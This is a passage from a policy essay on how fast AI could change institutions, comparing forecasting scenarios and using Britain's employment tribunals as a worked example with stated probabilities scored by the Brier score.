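The argument that AI will change institutions quickly goes roughly as follows. Automated researchers build better automated researchers, so years of progress happen in months. The resulting systems can do the paperwork, analysis and persuasion that slow an organisation down. Rival firms and states then adopt them because waiting looks dangerous, as they do in the British Take-Off scenario. On this view the past is a poor guide, because no earlier technology could do the work of the people resisting it.

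The two camps disagree first about AI's ability to do research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 are evidence that AI can be original, but they came in a field where proofs can be checked. If the gap closes during 2027, much of this disagreement will be resolved.

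The disagreement about institutions would remain. The weak effects on output and employment so far are consistent with the view of Kapoor and colleagues, but also with that of their opponents, who expect an abrupt change only after research is automated. The historical cases help a little more, because changes came quickly where one party could make them alone and slowly where many people had to agree.

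Most of the institutional changes in *AI 2027* are of the fast kind, such as a president invoking an existing law or a government signing a contract with a company. Running most of the economy without workers by 2029 would require a slower kind of change, because millions of employers, customers, insurers and licensing boards would have to accept it. So both camps could be partly right, with AI and a few powerful offices changing quickly while most institutions lag. That would worry anyone who relies on courts and legislatures to restrain those offices, and it matches none of the scenarios above.

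### One scenario with two institutional directions

The Transformation Economy scenario shows how an institution could be added to a scenario. By 2030, AI has pushed unemployment to recession levels, and everyone has access to expert legal drafting. The Government Office for Science writes that this loss of friction "overwhelms institutions", but does not say which ones or what they do next.

Britain's employment tribunals, which hear workers' claims against employers, are an obvious candidate for institutional change. More people would lose their jobs, and each could prepare a claim in minutes for almost nothing. Two opposite responses are plausible.

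| | Access narrows | Access widens |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Tribunals can't keep up, so officials ration claims | Tribunals use AI to sort claims and draft simple decisions for judges |
| Who can act | Ministers, or the committee that writes the procedure rules | The same, with judges' cooperation and money for new systems |
| Who gains | Employers and the Treasury | Workers with small or simple claims |
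| Early signpost, end of 2028 | Official consultation on fees or a permission stage | A trial in which AI drafts decisions on real claims |
| Result, end of 2032 | Claimants must pay or get permission before a claim proceeds | No such barrier, and tribunals decide at least 50% more claims a year than in 2025–26 |
| Illustrative probability | 30% | 15% |

The remaining 55 per cent covers all other outcomes, such as a growing queue with no reform. This share is the largest, and the deadline is two years after the scenario ends, because institutions have usually kept their form for longer than forecasters expected.

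The government has narrowed access to tribunals before. In 2013 it introduced fees of up to £1,200, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. Ministers were able to restrict access quickly, but the Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful in 2017, so an official who had foreseen only the restriction would have been wrong about the outcome.

A register entry needs a single direction of change, because its owner has to know when to act. A scenario serves a different purpose and can describe both directions, which the record supports because past forecasters so often got the direction wrong. The danger is that a scenario that allows for both outcomes can't be proved wrong.

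Stating probabilities prevents this, because the forecast can then be scored. One common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between each probability and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast that gives each outcome an equal chance scores 0.67 whatever happens. The forecast above scores 0.32 if none of the reforms happens, but 0.82 if access narrows, which is worse than giving equal chances.

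A department could use the pair of scenarios without breaking the rule that British policy stays fixed, because officials testing a redundancy scheme would treat the tribunals' response as another body's decision. If access to tribunals narrows, rights that depend on them become much harder to enforce, and the scheme needs another way to settle disputes. If access widens, far more employers will have to defend their decisions, so they need clearer rules. Publishing the number of claims, decisions and waiting cases every quarter would help in either scenario and cost little.

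The same exercise applies to Slow Burn. AI can already draft claims, so the tribunals could receive far more of them even if AI stopped improving now.
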